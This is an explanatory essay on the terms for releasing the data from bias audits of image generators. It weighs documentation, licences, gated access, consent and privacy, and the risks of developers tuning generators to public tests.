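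The savings are greater for a larger audit. Friedrich and colleagues estimate that running MAGBIG on DALL-E 3 and Imagen 3 would cost over $30,000. That is a little over four cents for each of 726,000 images (3,630 prompts, 100 images per prompt, two generators). At four cents an image, testing only the 150 ordinary job titles, in one language and on one generator, would cost about $600.

A manipulator could try ten wordings a hundred times each for $40, and could stop as soon as one worked. Checking someone else's average over hundreds of words takes far more images, so releasing the images saves a checker hundreds or thousands of dollars but a manipulator very little.

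An audit's image set can be too large to share easily. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* made 200 images per prompt for 3,217 prompts with each of five generators, or about 3.2 million images before any filtering. At one megabyte each, they would fill more than three terabytes. A sensible compromise is to release a random sample of the images with the labels for the full set, since a file of labels is small. If a classifier mislabels 5% of the images, people who check 1,000 random ones by hand can estimate that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

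Generated images can raise privacy concerns even though nobody posed for them. According to the datasheet for *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, a broad benchmark of image generators, face recognition might identify people in its generated images. Generators sometimes reproduce pictures from their training data, so a face may belong to a real person. Some images are also unpleasant. Holtermann and colleagues found that descriptions of nearly a quarter of the images Kandinsky 2.1 made from Chinese prompts included the word "blood", although the prompts only asked for people of various nationalities and cultures. Such images need a warning and perhaps a separate download, but neither problem is a reason to withhold the rest of the images.

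### Documentation

The best-known model for documenting a dataset is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021). They borrowed the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet describing its properties and proper use. In a datasheet, a dataset's makers answer questions about why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what it should and should not be used for, how they will distribute it and who will maintain it.

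Bender and Friedman designed the data statement for language data in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018). It covers why the makers selected the texts, which language varieties the texts include, and who the speakers and annotators were. The format suits an audit of prompt language because a translator from Madrid and one from Buenos Aires might choose different words for the same job.

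The data statement for Surface-over-Semantics is less than a page long. It gives the dataset's languages, purpose and translation method, and discloses that the translators were not professionals and that some came from the researchers' own networks. A separate table gives the background of one translator for each of the 13 languages other than English, so the results for a language like Amharic may depend on one person's choice of words.

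The same table also shows the privacy risk of thorough documentation. It lists each translator's age, sex, ethnicity, country of birth, country of residence and nationality, so somebody who knew the researchers could probably recognise a few of the translators. One entry gives an age range instead of an exact age, and doing the same for the others would have lost little information.

Documentation can also go out of date. The repository page for Surface-over-Semantics has carried an abstract in which all the tested generators strongly follow the prompt's language in at least three languages. In the published paper, one generator is an exception and the others do so in at least two. With a version number and a short list of changes, users could match each result to its data. BAFIS could use a similar note, because Klassert and colleagues write that they removed images without a visible face,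 yet the reported total of 21,140 is the number of images before any removal.

Conferences now require some of this information. GRAMVIS, MAGBIG and Surface-over-Semantics all appeared at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), where authors complete a responsible research checklist. They must say whether they discuss the risks of the work, the licence for any data they use or create, its intended use, and its documentation, including the languages and groups of people it covers. Authors may answer "no" and explain why, so a paper can pass without a licence or a data statement.

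Stable Bias appeared in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Since 2025, authors in that track have had to give reviewers access to their data and describe it in Croissant, a machine-readable format. The conference's general checklist also covers safeguards for releases with a high risk of misuse. An auditor releasing a list of job titles could reasonably answer that this item doesn't apply, but a sentence explaining why would be more informative.

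Machine-readable metadata is more practical than an ethics statement for keeping test datasets out of training data. A developer who assembles training data from thousands of sources won't read thousands of papers, but can filter out every dataset labeled as a test in its metadata.

### Gates, licences and consent

Gated access requires users to identify themselves and accept conditions before they can download a dataset. The hosting site Hugging Face lets dataset owners approve requests automatically or one at a time. An evaluation-only licence allows people to test a system with the data but not to train one. Consent is a separate matter and concerns what the people in the data agreed to.

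For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The politicians did not agree to take part, but they were public figures whose official portraits were already online. After the repeat test, Buolamwini and Gebru shared the photographs with other researchers only on request, which made it harder for companies to train on the exact test images.

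Sony AI took more care over consent when it built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in November 2025. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Sony paid the participants, obtained their informed consent and had them describe themselves, including their pronouns, so no annotator had to guess anyone's gender. Participants can withdraw. Users have to register and accept terms that limit use of the photographs to evaluating and reducing bias.

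Most people who audit generators use software to judge apparent gender, and FHIBE would let them measure that software's errors on people who have stated how they identify. Generated faces can't provide this test because they have no self-reported gender to compare against.

Strict terms make sense for FHIBE because somebody could use its photographs to train face recognition or to make fake pictures of the participants. A list of nouns doesn't expose anyone in this way. The contributors to a prompt audit are translators, annotators and voters, and the auditor needs their consent only for their own contributions. Klassert and colleagues had visitors to the BAFIS website accept a CC BY licence before comparing images, and the site collected no personally identifiable information.

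The Surface-over-Semantics data statement includes the restriction "not for training purposes". A data statement describes what the makers intend, so this restriction binds users only if a licence or an agreement repeats it. CC BY would not do this, because it permits training. An auditor who wants to forbid training needs a licence that does so, while one who prefers CC BY can still ask users not to train on the data.

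Enforcing a condition on generated images may be harder still. Under current US law, an image generated from a prompt alone generally has no copyright, so there is little for a copyright licence to cover. The auditor could instead make users sign a contract, but a contract doesn't bind someone who gets the images from a third party. The company that runs the generator may also have its own terms for using the images. Klassert and colleagues write that their use complied with the terms of the closed services they tested, but someone who reuses the images for another purpose has to check those terms again.

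### Objections to open release

One objection to public release is that companies can tune a generator to pass the test. If MAGBIG's 150 occupations are online, a developer can correct the bias for those and leave other occupations unchanged, so the generator's score would improve much more than its overall behaviour.

This is a real weakness, but it is less serious for an audit than for a school exam, where memorising the answers teaches a student nothing useful. A generator tuned to draw a balanced mix of people for 150 common occupations is better for everyone who asks for those occupations. Tuning to GRAMVIS would be less useful, because it includes subjects that few people want pictures of, such as succubi.

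Auditors can also keep some prompts private and compare the results:

tuning gap = bias on private prompts − bias on public prompts

A generator with a large positive gap has probably been corrected mainly for the public test. But the private set has to be fairly big. Suppose an auditor publishes 160 nouns and keeps 40 private, and the share of men varies between nouns with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Chance alone could produce a gap of about ten points in either direction, so only heavy tuning would be detectable.

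Private prompts also don't stay private for long with a hosted generator, because the auditor has to send them to the company's servers, where the company can record them. A more durable solution is to publish the method for making prompts, as Friedrich and colleagues did, so that other auditors can write new ones for each test.

Another objection is that licences and withdrawals don't work. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of people's images. The owners of two of the datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, had withdrawn them in 2019 after criticism over privacy and surveillance, but researchers went on using both, often through copies or derived datasets. Some developers had also trained models on data licensed only for non-commercial use, then released the models under licences that allowed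 commercial use. Peng and colleagues conclude that a dataset's makers need to look after it throughout its life, for example by recording what derives from it and, if they withdraw it, explaining clearly why.

These findings weaken the case for strict licences more than the case for open release. A licence mostly influences people who want to obey it, such as a company's engineers or a university laboratory. It is even less effective for a word list than for photographs, because someone who wants to misuse the list can read it once, remember *Buchhalter* and never copy the file. Auditors should therefore treat every release as permanent and not rely on a licence to protect a list that would be dangerous if misused.

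Gating also keeps out people with good reasons to use the data. An owner who approves requests by hand will more readily trust a university email address than a freelance journalist's. This is a serious loss for a multilingual audit, because native speakers are the most likely to spot a wrong article or an obsolete word, and many of them don't work at a well-funded laboratory. Those who don't are also the least able to spend $1,780 on making their own images. Automatic approval avoids most of this problem, but a manipulator can get through it by ticking a box.

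Finally, somebody could use a list of stereotypes to train a model, and such data is sometimes released for that purpose. TensorFlow's *md gender bias*, a collection of text data under the permissive MIT licence, is meant for training classifiers that detect gender bias, and it includes 222 pairs of masculine and feminine words. Such a classifier can help a developer remove biased text or help a manipulator select the most biased passages. The technique that Sheng and colleagues used to steer GPT-2 also relied on data from a bias study.

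Accidental training is more likely, because software that collects data from the web may pick up a public repository. Training on the prompts does little harm beyond spoiling the test. A new generator could in principle learn an old one's skews from the images, but all of GRAMVIS would make up only about 0.007% of a training set of 400 million images. Auditors can reduce the risk further by adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for when they remove test data, though this works only if developers look for it.

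A complete ban on training, such as a strict evaluation-only licence, could also stop developers from using an audit to correct a generator, even though they may need examples of what it gets wrong. FHIBE's terms avoid this by allowing work to reduce bias. An auditor who restricts training should make the same exception.

### Terms for an ordinary prompt audit

An audit of how job titles affect a generator's images gives little help to a manipulator, so the terms of release can be generous. The auditor should release the prompts, translation notes, code, results and a label for every image, without requiring an application. CC BY 4.0 suits the data because it lets companies use the data to fix their products, and the code needs a separate permissive licence. If the generator is hosted, the auditor should also save the images and publish them, or at least a random sample.

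A page of documentation is enough. It should give the exact version of the generator and the dates of the tests, because the results may not hold for the next version. It should also identify the reference distribution, the known errors in the word list and the intended use. A canary string and a request not to train on the data are easy to add. If the auditor tells the company first, the auditor can delay the whole release by a few weeks.

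Stricter terms need a specific reason, and they should apply only to the part of the release that causes the problem. Photographs of real people justify registration, limits on use and a way for participants to withdraw. Personal information about translators or voters justifies the same terms, though removing it is usually simpler. Violent or sexual images justify a separate download with a warning.

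A ranked list of inconspicuous job titles that shift the gender of a generator's output, updated for each new generator, would also justify restricting access, as would a program that produces such a list. The auditor could publish the average effect and a random sample of the words, and give the full list to the companies and to outside researchers who agree to check it. Those researchers should include native speakers without a university post. The restriction should also have an end date, because once the companies have fixed the effect or replaced the generators, the list is of little use to a manipulator but other researchers can still learn from it.
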